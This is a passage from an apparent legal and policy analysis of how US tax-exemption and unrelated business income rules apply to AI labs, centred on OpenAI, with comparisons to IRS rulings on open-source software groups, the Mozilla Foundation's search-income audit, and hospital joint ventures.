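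Under the ruling, such research benefits the public because publishing it adds to the body of useful scientific knowledge. A patent alone discloses too little, so the lab must publish substantially all the information that interested readers would find useful, as soon as the sponsor, acting with reasonable diligence, can secure its rights.

AI labs mostly protect their work by means other than patents, such as trade secrecy. A model's weights are the billions of learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and a lab can protect them indefinitely by not releasing them. Under the reasoning of the 1976 ruling, this is worse for exemption than waiting for a patent, because a lab that waits for a patent will eventually publish and one that relies on secrecy never has a reason to.

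The regulation refers to the processes and formulae themselves, which weakens the argument that a lab makes its results available by selling or giving almost anyone access to them. A person who puts questions to a model receives answers, not the model. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers to use those answers to develop competing models, which is hard to reconcile with availability on a nondiscriminatory basis.

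### How the IRS treats software charities

The IRS used to be more willing to grant tax exemption to developers of open-source software, which is code that anyone may inspect, change and reuse. The lawyer Jennifer Gniady writes in *IRS Continues to Close Open-Source Software Out of Tax-Exempt Universe* that the agency approved several such groups in the 1990s and the Mozilla Foundation in 2003. By 2010 the agency had put these applicants on an internal watch list. The tax blog Taxgirl reported that staff had "no specific guidance" and were to pass the cases to a manager. According to Gniady, a run of denials began in about 2012.

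In the best-known of these denials, the IRS (2014) rejected the Yorba Foundation's application after nearly four and a half years. Yorba, a San Francisco nonprofit, made a photo organizer and other free programs for the Linux operating system and published all its source code. The agency wrote that Yorba was not doing science because it had taken its software well past establishing research principles and was manufacturing products ready for use. It added that Yorba's testing fixed programming errors and tested no hypotheses. Yorba had pointed out that its tools could replace software costing up to $1,000 a license, and the IRS took this as evidence that it competed with commercial firms. The agency also found that publishing source code resembles releasing a product more than publishing research.

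The IRS rejected every other purpose that Yorba offered. It reasoned that people might learn from the code, but only incidentally, and that the users were not a charitable class because they had only the software in common. It also decided that software was not a public work like a bridge or a lake, partly because it had found no authority for treating the whole world as a community. Above all, anyone could use the programs for any purpose, including business and political campaigns, so the agency concluded that Yorba had a substantial nonexempt purpose.

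Jim Nelson, a Yorba developer, ridiculed this last argument in *The new 501(c)(3) and the future of free software* (2014). He wrote that a charity that plants trees does not stop being a charity because a tree happens to shade a café's customers. The EFF, a digital rights group, agreed with him that the argument conflicts with the basic freedoms in free software licenses.

Nelson has the stronger argument here. The IRS's regulation treats research as serving the public when a lab makes the results available to everyone on equal terms, and any company may then use them for profit. The agency can't reasonably fault a research charity for meeting that condition. The IRS's point about routine product development is much stronger, because it concerns the daily work of Yorba's staff. No court considered either point. Yorba had 30 days to protest and decided that it could not afford to.

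The IRS has used similar reasoning to deny exemption to later applicants, some with projects closer to commercial AI. The IRS (2019) refused a group whose discussion software used artificial intelligence to sort comments into common themes. The software was free for governments and charities, while other organizations paid. The agency called the paid version a business and added that giving free services to charities is not necessarily charitable. In 2021 the IRS refused a research-management platform that, like ChatGPT, offered free accounts and paid upgrades. One objection was that users could keep their research results private, according to *Determination Letter 202129017* (2021), a summary by the tax research site Ezel. Three years later the IRS refused a group that ran AI programming competitions because the technology companies that hosted them gained publicity and access to recruits,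 as Ezel's *Determination Letter 202422013* (2024) explains.

Doing real research alongside software development has not been enough to qualify for exemption. The IRS (2025) denied exemption to developers of tools for evading internet censorship who also studied how censors block traffic. The agency held that software work is incidental to commercial operations even when the code is open. GiftLaw's *Tax-Exempt Status Denied for Software Organization* (2026) describes another denial, released in February 2026, to a group that wrote patches for mobile apps.

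An AI charity seeking a more favorable precedent would probably start with *Forest Press* (1954), which the IRS had to distinguish in its 2019 letter. Forest Press developed the Dewey Decimal System for classifying books and licensed it to libraries. More than 90% of American libraries had adopted the system, and the Tax Court saw it as an aid to education and research, with only incidental benefits to private persons. Companies buy general-purpose AI models to make money, so it would be hard to call their gains incidental, even if the models are just as widely useful.

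The denials do not amount to a ban. Ezel's *Determination Letter 202550032* (2025) points out that nobody may cite them as precedent. The IRS also explains its refusals at length but not its approvals, so the published reasoning comes from rejected applications. The Mill Law Center, a firm that advises nonprofits, argues in *More 501(c)(3) Rejections* that the agency overcorrected but has since settled near the right approach, under which open-source groups with a strong charitable, educational or scientific connection should qualify. Gniady is less satisfied and wants formal guidance.

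### When a charity looks too much like a business

Even if AI development counts as science, a charity can lose its exemption by running an otherwise exempt activity the way a business would. Judges derived this rule, called the commerciality doctrine, from the word "exclusively" in section 501(c)(3), which does not state the rule itself.

In *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a single nonexempt purpose, if substantial, destroys the exemption, however many good purposes accompany it. The Washington, D.C., bureau claimed to be educational because it taught the public about fraud, but the Court found that it also aimed to promote a profitable business community. In *American Institute for Economic Research v. United States* (1962), the U.S. Court of Claims ruled against a research institute on similar grounds because it sold two of its publications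 purely for gain.

Courts then needed a way to tell whether an organization had a commercial purpose. In *B.S.W. Group v. Commissioner* (1978), the Tax Court considered a company that planned to sell consulting services, mostly to nonprofits, at close to cost. The court found the company's case for exemption weaker because it competed with commercial firms, offered nothing below cost, sought no donations and did not limit its clients to charities.

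*Living Faith v. Commissioner* (1991) involved vegetarian restaurants and health food stores run on Seventh-day Adventist principles. The appeals court did not doubt that the owners' religious beliefs were sincere, but the prices, opening hours and advertising were those of ordinary restaurants. In *Airlie Foundation v. IRS* (2003), a conference center lost its exemption partly because it advertised and earned substantial income from weddings and other private events. The court also considered whether an organization's financial reserves are reasonable.

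Recent decisions take the same approach. In October 2024 the Fifth Circuit applied the 1945 test and ruled against Memorial Hermann Accountable Care Organization, a Texas health care network that had sought exemption as a social welfare organization. The IRS relied on *B.S.W. Group* in a denial released on 15 May 2026. According to Ezel's *Determination Letter 202620005* (2026), the applicant sold solar power to low-income households for less than the local utility charged, and the agency found that neither the discount nor the customers' poverty made selling electricity charitable. By that standard, selling cheap access to AI would not be charitable either.

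Critics object that the doctrine has little basis in the statute. Section 501(c)(3) does not bar charities from advertising or charging market prices, and the regulation expressly permits a substantial business that furthers the exempt purpose. When Congress addressed unfair competition by charities in 1950, it taxed their unrelated businesses but not their related ones. Courts have also applied the doctrine inconsistently. In 1984 an appeals court overturned the revocation of a religious publisher's exemption in *Presbyterian and Reformed Publishing v. Commissioner*, reasoning that rising sales did not prove a change of purpose.

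The argument for considering commerciality is that nobody can observe a purpose directly. Every applicant describes its aims in charitable terms, so a court has to infer the real ones from conduct, and the regulation requires the IRS to consider "all the circumstances", including the relative size of the business and the exempt activities. This is a good reason to treat commerciality as evidence, but it does little to justify the cases that seem to treat resemblance to a business as disqualifying in itself, since hospitals and universities advertise, compete and charge high prices without losing their exemptions.

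OpenAI's business would do badly on almost every factor. It competes with Google and Anthropic, advertises, sells to anyone and raises its money from investors. Its free access for many users counts in its favor, but its commercial rivals offer that too.

The business may not count as the charity's own activity, however. Tax law generally attributes a partnership's activities to its partners, but it treats a corporation as separate from its shareholders unless they effectively run it. OpenAI's for-profit arm began in 2019 as a partnership, so its commercial character could have counted against the nonprofit. Since October 2025 the for-profit arm has been a corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, so the Foundation can argue that its own activities are making grants, holding shares and overseeing safety, and that selling ChatGPT subscriptions is the corporation's activity.

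If that argument holds, the restructuring made the exemption safer without making the products any more charitable, the sort of result Jones complains about. It also gives the Foundation an awkward incentive to supervise the company less closely, because closer supervision makes it harder to say that the company's sales are not the Foundation's own. But a committee that can halt a dangerous release is still doing much less than day-to-day management.

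### What OpenAI told the IRS in 2016

OpenAI applied for exemption on 1 September 2016 and received it on 3 November. Yorba had waited about 25 times as long and was refused. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI described research whose outcome nobody knew. According to the Associated Press, which obtained the application, OpenAI planned to train an agent to solve a wide variety of games, build a robot to do housework and develop technology that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language. It also promised to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis", which repeats almost word for word the first way the regulation allows research to qualify as being in the public interest.

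| Subject | The 2016 application | Later practice |
|---|---|---|
| Research results | Regular release on OpenAI's website | Many papers, but the 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training method |
| Software | Shared under open-source licenses | Flagship models closed since GPT-3 in 2020; two language models with public weights in August 2025 |
| Commercial products | No plan to play any role in developing them | Subscriptions and paid access for developers |
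| Joint ventures with businesses | None planned | A for-profit arm with outside investors from 2019 |
| Intellectual property | OpenAI intends to retain ownership | Research moved to the for-profit arm, which licensed technology to Microsoft |

The promise to keep ownership of the intellectual property caused no problem under the regulation in 2016 because it came with a promise to release the results. A charity may own any number of copyrights if the public can use the work. Once the flagship models were closed, keeping that ownership became something the regulation forbids a scientific charity to do.

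Breaking these promises was not in itself a violation. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that the application looked typical, that plans may develop later, and that OpenAI had reported its changes on its annual returns. But an approval letter protects a charity only while the charity's character, purposes and methods of operation stay substantially the same, so OpenAI cannot cite the 2016 letter as proof that the IRS approved of a closed, commercial lab. OpenAI still described its mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" on its 2023 return.

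OpenAI was also less committed to openness internally than its application suggests. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published in 2024, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told other founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Eight months later, OpenAI told the IRS that regularly sharing its research with the public was central to its mission. The email is some evidence that OpenAI's later secrecy was not simply due to investors' demands, since it had no investors at the time. It also suggests that the founders already expected to depart from what OpenAI would ask the IRS to approve.

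### Whether safety can justify withholding results

The 1976 ruling dealt with secrecy for business reasons. Neither the ruling nor the regulation mentions research that might be dangerous to publish.

Withholding such research can arguably serve the public interest. For example, a charity that discovered an easy way to make a pathogen more lethal would not serve the public by posting it online. The regulation lists the search for a cure for a disease as an example of research that benefits the public, without explicitly requiring publication, and research for a government agency qualifies even if it is classified. The law therefore doesn't equate the public interest with publication.

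The rule on retained property is the main obstacle because it has no exception for safety. It does let a charity withhold an insubstantial portion of its results, so a lab that publishes everything except a few dangerous findings should satisfy the rule, though one that withholds its principal models probably would not.

That lab might do best to seek exemption as a charity that protects the public from dangerous AI, since the retention rule only prevents an organization from qualifying as a scientific one. The IRS would no doubt object that a research lab can't avoid the research rules by calling itself something else. That objection would be reasonable if the lab spent most of its time training models for sale, but much weaker if the lab mainly studied how models fail.

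Motive is the other difficulty. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, however, gave both the "competitive landscape" and safety implications as reasons for leaving out the technical details. The 1976 ruling rejects competitive reasons for withholding research. Under *Better Business Bureau*, a sincere safety reason would not make the project exempt if the commercial reason was also substantial.

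OpenAI could answer that competition is a safety problem. If a race between labs makes accidents more likely, then a technique that makes training cheaper is dangerous if a careless rival gets it, and keeping it secret protects the public as well as the company's profits. The argument may be right, but it would justify secrecy about nearly anything of commercial value, and a tax agency could not accept it without abandoning the publication test.

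A lab's conduct is a better guide than its stated reasons. A lab that withholds results for safety should still publish its safety findings, let outside researchers study the closed models, and reconsider once equally capable models are public. Selling access is consistent with withholding weights for safety, since a lab can monitor customers and cut off those who cause harm, but cannot recall weights it has released. Before publishing the weights of two of its models in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain them to help with biological or cyber attacks. Such tests show that a lab can decide model by model whether to release weights, and they would give the IRS evidence beyond the lab's own statements.

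### What would settle the question

A revenue ruling could resolve most of the legal uncertainty. The IRS would need to describe an exempt lab that trains a general-purpose model, publishes its safety research, keeps the weights secret and sells access to the model. It would then have to decide whether access through an app makes the results publicly available, and whether the lab may withhold the rest because of a documented danger.

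A court might settle the question first. An applicant that the IRS turns down can ask the Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to declare it exempt, but only after exhausting its appeals within the agency. Yorba and the discussion-software group both gave up before that stage. An open-source AI developer with money for lawyers could force a judge to decide where research ends and product development begins.

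For OpenAI, much depends on how its operating companies were classified for tax purposes between 2019 and October 2025. If they were partnerships, the IRS could treat the sale of closed models in those years as the nonprofit's own activity and ask whether it furthered an exempt purpose. If a corporation stood between the nonprofit and the sales, the IRS would first have to show that the nonprofit ran that corporation as an extension of itself.

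## How income from AI products is taxed

For 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's nonprofit reported total revenue of $44,485 on its Form 990, none of it from an unrelated business. Customers paid a company controlled by the nonprofit to use OpenAI's models. Tax law treats such a company's income very differently from income a charity earns itself, which explains much about how OpenAI arranged its business.

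### When a charity owes tax on a business

Until 1950, many courts let a charity earn tax-free profits from any business, as long as the profits went to charity. The best-known example was the C.F. Mueller Company, a macaroni maker whose profits went to New York University's law school. Competitors objected, and Congress created the unrelated business income tax. According to Treas. Reg. 1.513-1, the main aim was to end "a source of unfair competition" by taxing charities' unrelated businesses like the companies they compete with.

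Under the regulation, a charity owes the tax on income from a trade or business if it carries on the business regularly and the business is not substantially related to its exempt purpose.

An AI lab that sells subscriptions all year clearly meets the first two conditions, so whether its income is taxed depends on the third. To count as related, a business must contribute importantly to the charity's exempt purpose. If the charity runs the business on a larger scale than that purpose reasonably requires, the excess counts as unrelated.

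The regulation's most useful example for AI is a research organization that keeps an experimental dairy herd. The organization can sell the milk tax-free because the research produces milk anyway. If it makes the milk into ice cream and pastries, it owes tax on the profits. By analogy, a lab that trained a model as an experiment might owe no tax on income from selling access to it, but would owe tax on profits from office software built around the model.

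The IRS can also divide one product into several activities. The regulation treats advertising in a charity's journal as a separate business, even if the articles are educational. A charity whose free chatbot furthered its purpose could therefore owe tax on income from advertisements shown beside the answers.

Section 511 of the tax code taxes a charity's unrelated business income at the ordinary corporate rate, which has been 21% since 2018. The charity deducts the costs of the business and pays tax only on the profit.

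### Income that escapes the tax

Section 512 excludes most investment income from unrelated business taxable income, including dividends, interest, royalties and gains from selling property other than the charity's stock in trade. A charity does not undercut other businesses' prices merely by owning shares.

The exclusion for capital gains matters most to the OpenAI Foundation, because nearly all of its wealth is stock. The exclusion shrinks if a charity buys the shares with borrowed money. Borrowing to make grants, with shares the charity already owns as collateral, does not normally shrink it.

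A royalty is a payment for the use of intangible property, such as a patent, a copyright or a trademark. In *Sierra Club v. Commissioner* (1996), a federal appeals court held that royalties do not include payment for services. A charity would have a good claim to the royalty exclusion if it only licensed a model's weights to a company. If it ran the model on its own servers and charged customers for each use, it would be selling a service, which is how the AI industry earns most of its revenue from developers.

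Section 512 also excludes some research income from tax. Any charity can exclude income from research it does for a government. An organization that exists primarily to carry on fundamental research, with results "freely available to the general public", can exclude income from research for anyone, including a company. The lab that OpenAI described to the IRS in 2016 might have qualified, in which case it could have done paid research for Microsoft tax-free. A lab that keeps its main results secret does not qualify, and the exclusion never covers product sales.

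### Why charities put a business in a taxable corporation

A partnership pays no income tax. Its partners owe tax on their shares of its profits, and a charity must treat its share of an unrelated business as if it had run the business directly. Suppose an AI partnership makes a $1 billion profit from an unrelated business and a charity has a 30% share. The charity owes 21% of $300 million, or $63 million, even if the partnership keeps all the cash to buy computers. The partnership's activities also count as the charity's own, so an unrelated business that grows large enough can threaten the charity's exemption.

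A corporation prevents both problems. It pays tax on its own profits and distributes the rest as dividends, which the charity receives tax-free. Tax lawyers call such a corporation a blocker. But the corporation owes tax even on a business that the charity could have run tax-free as part of its mission.

Without a further rule, a charity could avoid most of the tax on its subsidiary's profit. It could charge the subsidiary a large royalty for a trademark, or lend it money at interest. The subsidiary would deduct the payments from its taxable profit and the charity would exclude them from its own taxable income, so neither would pay tax on the money.

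Under section 512(b)(13), a charity that owns more than 50% of a corporation's stock, by vote or by value, must pay tax on interest, rent, annuities and royalties it receives from that corporation. The rule does not cover dividends because a corporation cannot deduct them.

According to the IRS's *Publication 598*, however, the charity owes tax only to the extent that the payment reduced the subsidiary's net unrelated income or increased its net unrelated loss. Under section 512, this calculation excludes income that would be related if the subsidiary were itself a charity with its parent's purposes. A royalty from a controlled subsidiary can therefore be tax-free if the subsidiary's business furthers the charity's mission.

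### The same $100 million earned four ways

Suppose an AI business makes a $100 million profit and everything left after tax goes to the charity. The table applies the 21% federal rate and ignores state taxes and minor deductions. In the royalty cases, the $100 million is the company's profit before it pays the royalty, and the royalty is a fair price for what the charity licenses to it.

| How the charity receives the profit | Company's tax | Charity's tax | Charity keeps | Total tax if the business is related to the mission |
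|---|---|---|---|---|
| It runs the business directly | None | $21 million | $79 million | None |
| A corporation it wholly owns pays dividends | $21 million | None | $79 million | $21 million |
| A subsidiary it controls pays a royalty | None | $21 million | $79 million | None |
| A company it does not control pays a royalty | None | None | $100 million | None |

If the business is unrelated, the first three methods result in the same tax. Only a royalty from an independent company avoids the tax, but other shareholders own at least half of such a company and would rarely agree to pay its entire profit to the charity. The IRS can also refuse the company's deduction for any part of the royalty that exceeds what the property is worth.

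If the business is related to the charity's exempt purpose, the corporation paying dividends is the only choice with a large tax bill. A charity confident that its products serve its mission would save tax by selling them itself. OpenAI also needed investors, so its decision to use a company isn't evidence that it lacked this confidence.

### OpenAI's company before the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's operating company was a limited liability company, OpenAI LLC. Federal law lets such a company choose to be taxed as a partnership or a corporation. Aprill and colleagues found from the nonprofit's tax returns that OpenAI LLC had chosen to be taxed as a corporation. It sat beneath a limited partnership, which would have passed any income straight up to the nonprofit. Because OpenAI LLC was taxed as a corporation, however, the partnership received dividends from it.

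This makes it hard for the IRS to treat sales of closed models as the nonprofit's own activity, at least by 2021, the year of the tax return that Aprill and colleagues cite. The IRS's best argument would be that the nonprofit ran the company through a management company it wholly owned.

The choice cost OpenAI little at the time because a company that loses money owes no income tax. Its investors gave up more, because partners can often deduct a partnership's losses from their other income, while a corporation keeps its losses and can use them only once it has profits of its own.

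The nonprofit also reported that OpenAI LLC was not a controlled entity under section 512(b)(13). Aprill and colleagues infer that the nonprofit's interest was 50% or less. If so, the nonprofit could govern the company completely without controlling it for tax purposes, because the power to manage a company differs from owning its stock. The nonprofit could then have received royalties from OpenAI LLC tax-free. Its total revenue in 2022 was $44,485, so any royalties it received that year were evidently small.

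### Whether the Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC for tax purposes

The answer may have changed in October 2025. By value, the Foundation's 26% stake is far below the threshold. The law treats some options as shares the holder already owns, but the Foundation's warrant depends on a very large rise in the share price, so it probably does not count yet.

The result could be different if control is measured by vote. Under Section 512(b)(13), more than half of either the vote or the value is enough for control. The Foundation's Class N stock lets it choose the company's directors, and in other parts of tax law, courts measure voting power mainly by the power to elect the board. In *Alumax v. Commissioner* (1999), a federal appeals court started from that power and then asked whether special restrictions had weakened the board. By this measure, the Foundation probably has more than half of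 the vote, which would make OpenAI Group PBC a controlled entity.

OpenAI could reply that the Class N stock carries a narrow right to appoint directors, while the ordinary shares carry most other votes. That argument would be awkward for a charity that has assured two attorneys general that it remains in charge. Every charity that files Form 990 must state whether it has a controlled entity under section 512(b)(13), so the Foundation has to take a position.

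Little money depends on the classification for now, because the Foundation expects to fund itself through dividends and sales of shares, which it can receive tax-free whether or not it controls the company. The classification would matter if the Foundation lent the company money or licensed technology to it. The Foundation could then owe tax on the company's payments even while the company was losing money, because the payments would increase the company's loss. Its best defense would be that selling AI furthers its charitable purpose, which would reopen the dispute over what counts as an exempt purpose.

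### Mozilla's dispute over search income

The Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser, had to defend to the IRS how it treated this kind of income. Firefox was free, but search companies, mainly Google, paid to be included in it.

Mozilla first argued that its search income was related to its purpose. It received $4.4 million from search in 2004, or 76% of its revenue, and paid no tax on it. According to The Register's *Firefox millions* (2008), Mozilla said in its tax return that the arrangement helped to spread the browser and so made the internet more accessible. The Register doubted that a search box helped to spread the browser.

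In August 2005 the foundation moved the search contracts and most of its staff to a new subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation. About 36 people worked for the company and three stayed at the foundation, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The company would earn the search income, and the foundation could remain tax-exempt.

Mitchell Baker, who led the new company, wrote in *Organizing the Mozilla Project Mozilla Corporation* (2005) that lawyers understood how nonprofit law applied to museums and universities, but not to a charity that distributed consumer software. It was difficult to know which commercial deals were appropriate, Baker wrote, and a taxable company had more freedom. Frank Hecker, the foundation's policy director, admitted in *The Mozilla Foundation reorganization* (2005) that the structure made it harder to balance public and commercial aims,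 but he thought that turning business away would have meant giving up money for the public purpose.

The new company dealt with future income, but the foundation had already received search payments in 2004 and the first part of 2005, and for these it now relied on a different argument. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2006), the foundation's lawyers considered most of the payments to be royalties, which would be tax-free even if the business was unrelated. The foundation acknowledged that no direct authority covered similar payments to nonprofits, and it could not conclude that the IRS would probably agree. It therefore set aside $13.25 million for the possible tax, about 44% of the group's net assets.

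Mozilla's argument that Google's payments were royalties was plausible but not strong. Google was paying for a place in a well-known product, much as a company pays to use a well-known name. But it was also paying Mozilla to send it users, which looks more like advertising or a referral service. Mozilla's position was harder to defend because the foundation accepted that its commissions for sending shoppers to Amazon were unrelated business income, and set aside $147,000 for tax on them in 2005. The foundation never had to explain to a court why sending people to a search engine was different.

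The amounts in the table come from the 2005 accounts and from the Mozilla Foundation's accounts for 2006 and Mozilla Foundation's accounts for 2007.

| Year | Search income, foundation and company | Company's income tax for the year | Foundation's reserve at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $50.5 million | $7.6 million | $13.3 million |
| 2006 | $61.5 million | $19.1 million | $14.0 million |
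| 2007 | $68.2 million | $16.8 million | $14.8 million |

The company's tax bill over the three years was about $43.5 million, nearly three times the reserve. If the royalty argument was right, Mozilla could have avoided much of that by leaving the contracts in the foundation. But an exempt charity with tens of millions of dollars in search income would have struggled to show that it was not a commercial business.

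### The examination and settlement

The IRS began examining the Mozilla Foundation's 2004 and 2005 tax years in November 2007, according to the foundation's accounts for 2008. In a later announcement, Baker dated the audit to 2008, the year Mozilla's published accounts disclosed it. In September 2008 the examiners said they intended to ask the agency's National Office how to classify the search income. The foundation responded in December but had received no substantive reply by the end of October 2009. Meanwhile, the IRS had extended the examination to 2006 and 2007.

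The examiners also asked about the exemption itself and about whether the foundation was still a public charity. Because so much of its income came from search, the foundation fell short of the usual threshold of one-third public support and relied on a more flexible test with a 10% minimum. It estimated that failing this test would cost it about $100,000 in tax on its investment income. Failing would also have subjected it to the limits on how much of a business a private foundation may own, a greater danger that the estimate did not include, since the foundation owned all of the Mozilla Corporation.

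In May 2011 the IRS accepted the Mozilla Foundation's Form 990 returns for all four years, including its status as a public charity. According to the foundation's 2010 accounts, only the tax on the 2004 and 2005 search income remained in dispute, and the case had gone to the IRS appeals office.

The Mozilla Foundation settled with the IRS for $1.5 million and closed the matter on 29 June 2012. Its accounts for 2011 describe this as less than 10% of the $16 million it had originally set aside. That reserve also covered state taxes, so the payment was probably closer to 12% of the federal amount at stake, judging by how Mozilla divided the reserve when releasing it. Baker (2012), in *Mozilla Foundation IRS Audit Now Closed*, called the result very positive and said $15 million was now available for the mission.

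Later that year Mozilla changed how the company paid its parent, the Mozilla Foundation. The company had been paying $10,000 a year to use the Mozilla name, and in 2012 it also paid a dividend of $2.5 million. From 19 December 2012 it owed the foundation 2% of its net revenues related to the trademarks, an amount expected to be about $6 million in 2013, according to the foundation's 2012 accounts. This payment is a royalty from a controlled subsidiary. Compared with a dividend paid from the same pre-tax profit, it would save tax only to the extent that the company's business was related to the foundation's purpose.

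### Whether the tax restrained Mozilla

There is little sign that the tax kept Mozilla closer to its mission. The group's royalties, nearly all from search, reached $304.5 million in 2012, and about 90% of them came from one search company. A tax on profit reduces what a deal earns, but it doesn't change which deal is more profitable. Mozilla maintained that the money did not influence its products, and said in the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla 2007 Financial FAQ* that it did not vet its initiatives with Google. If that is true, Mozilla's governance and open way of working deserve the credit, since the company would have owed the same tax whether or not the money influenced its products.

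Uncertainty about the law may have been a stronger restraint than the tax itself. Before 2005, Mozilla hesitated over commercial deals because it did not know which ones a charity could make. Once it had a taxable company, it could accept such deals and pay the tax. The dispute over taxes for the earlier years tied up millions of dollars that the foundation could have spent on its mission, and it turned out not to owe most of that money.

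The Mozilla case suggests that IRS enforcement may not be enough to make the law work. The agency investigated for more than four years and questioned Mozilla's exemption as well as its tax. The case ended with a modest payment for two old tax years and no reported change in how Mozilla did business. A settlement sets no precedent, and the IRS never published its reasoning, so other charities still do not know whether payments like Google's are royalties.

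Mozilla had no outside investors and gave its staff no stock options, so its case cannot show how the tax works where private owners share the profit. At OpenAI, the corporate tax does not limit those owners' share. It also does not favor products that serve the mission, so OpenAI Group PBC owes the same 21% on profits from a tool that detects dangerous models as on profits from a chatbot designed to keep people talking.

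## Whether the charity controls its commercial venture

A charity that goes into partnership with investors can lose its tax exemption by letting them take control, even though control doesn't affect the tax a company owes on its profits. The IRS and the courts developed this rule in disputes over a play, several hospitals and a university's training courses, and OpenAI's 2019 documents follow it closely.

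### From a play to a pair of hospitals

Plumstead Theatre Society, a charity, was co-producing a play when it ran short of money for its share of the costs. It formed a limited partnership with two individuals and a company. Plumstead was the general partner, responsible for running the business, and the others were limited partners, who put in money but did not manage it. Jones recounts that the IRS argued such a partnership was inherently inconsistent with exemption. The Tax Court disagreed in 1980, partly because the investors had no control over Plumstead's operations, and an appeals court affirmed the decision.

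A charity can be denied exemption if it is a general partner but has no real authority. In *Housing Pioneers v. Commissioner* (1993), a charity became a 1% general partner in existing partnerships to split tax benefits with the investors. It managed nothing and had only a vague role surveying tenants' needs, and the Tax Court ruled against it. Investors can also control a charity without any formal power over it. In *est of Hawaii v. Commissioner* (1979), several companies controlled a nonprofit through contracts, and it failed to qualify for exemption even though the fees it paid them were reasonable.

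The IRS drew on these cases in its main statement on joint ventures, *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998). The ruling compares two hypothetical charities. Each moves its hospital and all its other operating assets into a company it owns jointly with a for-profit chain, and both companies count as partnerships for tax purposes. Each charity gets a share equal in value to what it put in and plans to spend its distributions on health grants. The two ventures differ in who runs the hospital and for what purpose.

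| | Charity that stays exempt | Charity that loses its exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Governing board | Charity picks three of five members | Charity and chain pick three members each |
| Purpose and profit | Binding duty to the community overrides profit | No binding charitable duty |
| Daily management | Unrelated company; renewal needs both sides' consent | Chain's subsidiary, which can renew its own contract |
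| Top executives | Board majority selects them | Charity agrees in advance to two of the chain's former managers |
| Contracts needing board approval | All above a set amount | Only unusually large ones |

The IRS reasoned that the second hospital could turn poor patients away. Its charity could block a proposal but could not start a new program unless at least one of the chain's appointees voted for it. The charity's appointees would also get most of their information from executives with ties to the chain. The planned grants did not preserve the charity's exemption, because the hospital's work still counted as the charity's own.

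### Redlands, St. David's and the university

Redlands Surgical Services was a California nonprofit whose only activity was to help run a surgery center through two layers of partnerships. It and a for-profit partner each named two of the four managing directors. An affiliate of the partner managed the center under a 15-year contract that the affiliate alone could extend. In 1999 the United States Tax Court held in *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* that the nonprofit had "ceded effective control" to private parties and was not tax-exempt. The court looked for "formal or informal control" sufficient to further charitable purposes, according to the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2004-51* (2004), and did not accept the center's benefits to patients as a substitute. An appeals court affirmed the decision in 2001.

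St. David's Health Care System, a charity in Austin, Texas, formed a partnership with the hospital company HCA because of financial difficulties, according to Quimbee's *St. David's Health Care System v. United States*. St. David's contributed all its hospitals, and each side appointed half of the partnership's board. The partnership agreement required the hospitals to serve the community and let St. David's dissolve the partnership if its tax exemption was at risk. When the IRS revoked the exemption, St. David's paid the tax under protest and sued, and at first it won without a trial.

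In *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003), the Fifth Circuit set aside the charity's earlier victory. It held that a charity that cedes control to a for-profit partner should lose its exemption, even if the partnership provides a great deal of charitable care. The Austin Chronicle's *Naked City* (2003) reported that the judges also questioned whether St. David's could really dissolve the partnership and return to operating alone.

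In March 2004, a jury found that St. David's had kept enough control. The government decided not to appeal, according to *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004). Losing could have cost the hospital nearly $40 million in back taxes, interest and penalties. The verdict shows that a charity with half the votes can win on the facts, but it sets no precedent, so later courts look to the 2003 opinion. At least one other hospital has lost its exemption because it lacked control of a joint venture, according to *Hospital involved in joint venture with for-profit entity loses tax-exempt status*.

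These disputes involved charities that had put most or all of their work into a partnership. Aitsebaomo, a tax lawyer, recounts that lawyers and scholars also wanted to know whether a charity needed as much control over a small side venture. In its 2004 ruling, the IRS let a university keep its exemption when it owned half of a company offering video courses for schoolteachers. The university and its partner each chose three directors. The university alone approved the curriculum, materials and instructors, while its partner chose the locations and the camera operators.

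Mondaq's *Court decision and IRS revenue ruling provide additional support* describes the ruling, which concerned a university's venture offering courses, as the IRS's first explicit recognition that a charity does not always need a majority of the votes. The university controlled the decisions that made the courses educational. An AI charity might similarly leave sales to its investors and keep the final say on safety, but the ruling covered a venture that was an insubstantial part of the university's activities.

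A charity that puts its main work into a partnership needs the legal power to direct the partnership and the practical ability to use that power. The partnership agreement should rank the charitable purpose above profit. Contracts should be at arm's length, meaning on terms that unrelated parties would accept.

### OpenAI's 2019 documents

OpenAI's nonprofit had more formal control than the charity that the IRS approved in 1998, because the nonprofit's management company had authority over both the for-profit partnership and the operating company. OpenAI's investors had no right to choose any of the nonprofit's directors, whereas the hospital chain in the 1998 case chose two of five board members.

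Aprill and colleagues report that the investors' paperwork began with a boxed notice that put the mission ahead of profit. Under the notice, the general partner could reinvest all the cash flow in research and owe the limited partners nothing. The paperwork also warned that the company might never make a profit, and an investor who had accepted that warning would struggle to sue the managers for putting safety ahead of returns.

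But the warning did not require the company to do anything charitable. The approved hospital had to serve a broad cross-section of its community, which an outsider could check, whereas OpenAI's managers owed their duty to a mission that the nonprofit's own board interpreted.

OpenAI's contract rule was narrower than the one in the 2004 ruling. The university's venture had to deal at arm's length with everyone, including its for-profit partner. OpenAI's Form 990 described such a requirement only for contracts with the nonprofit, so the requirement would not have covered the operating company's purchases of computing from Microsoft. The nonprofit also reported that it had no written joint venture policy.

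### Whether the joint venture rules applied

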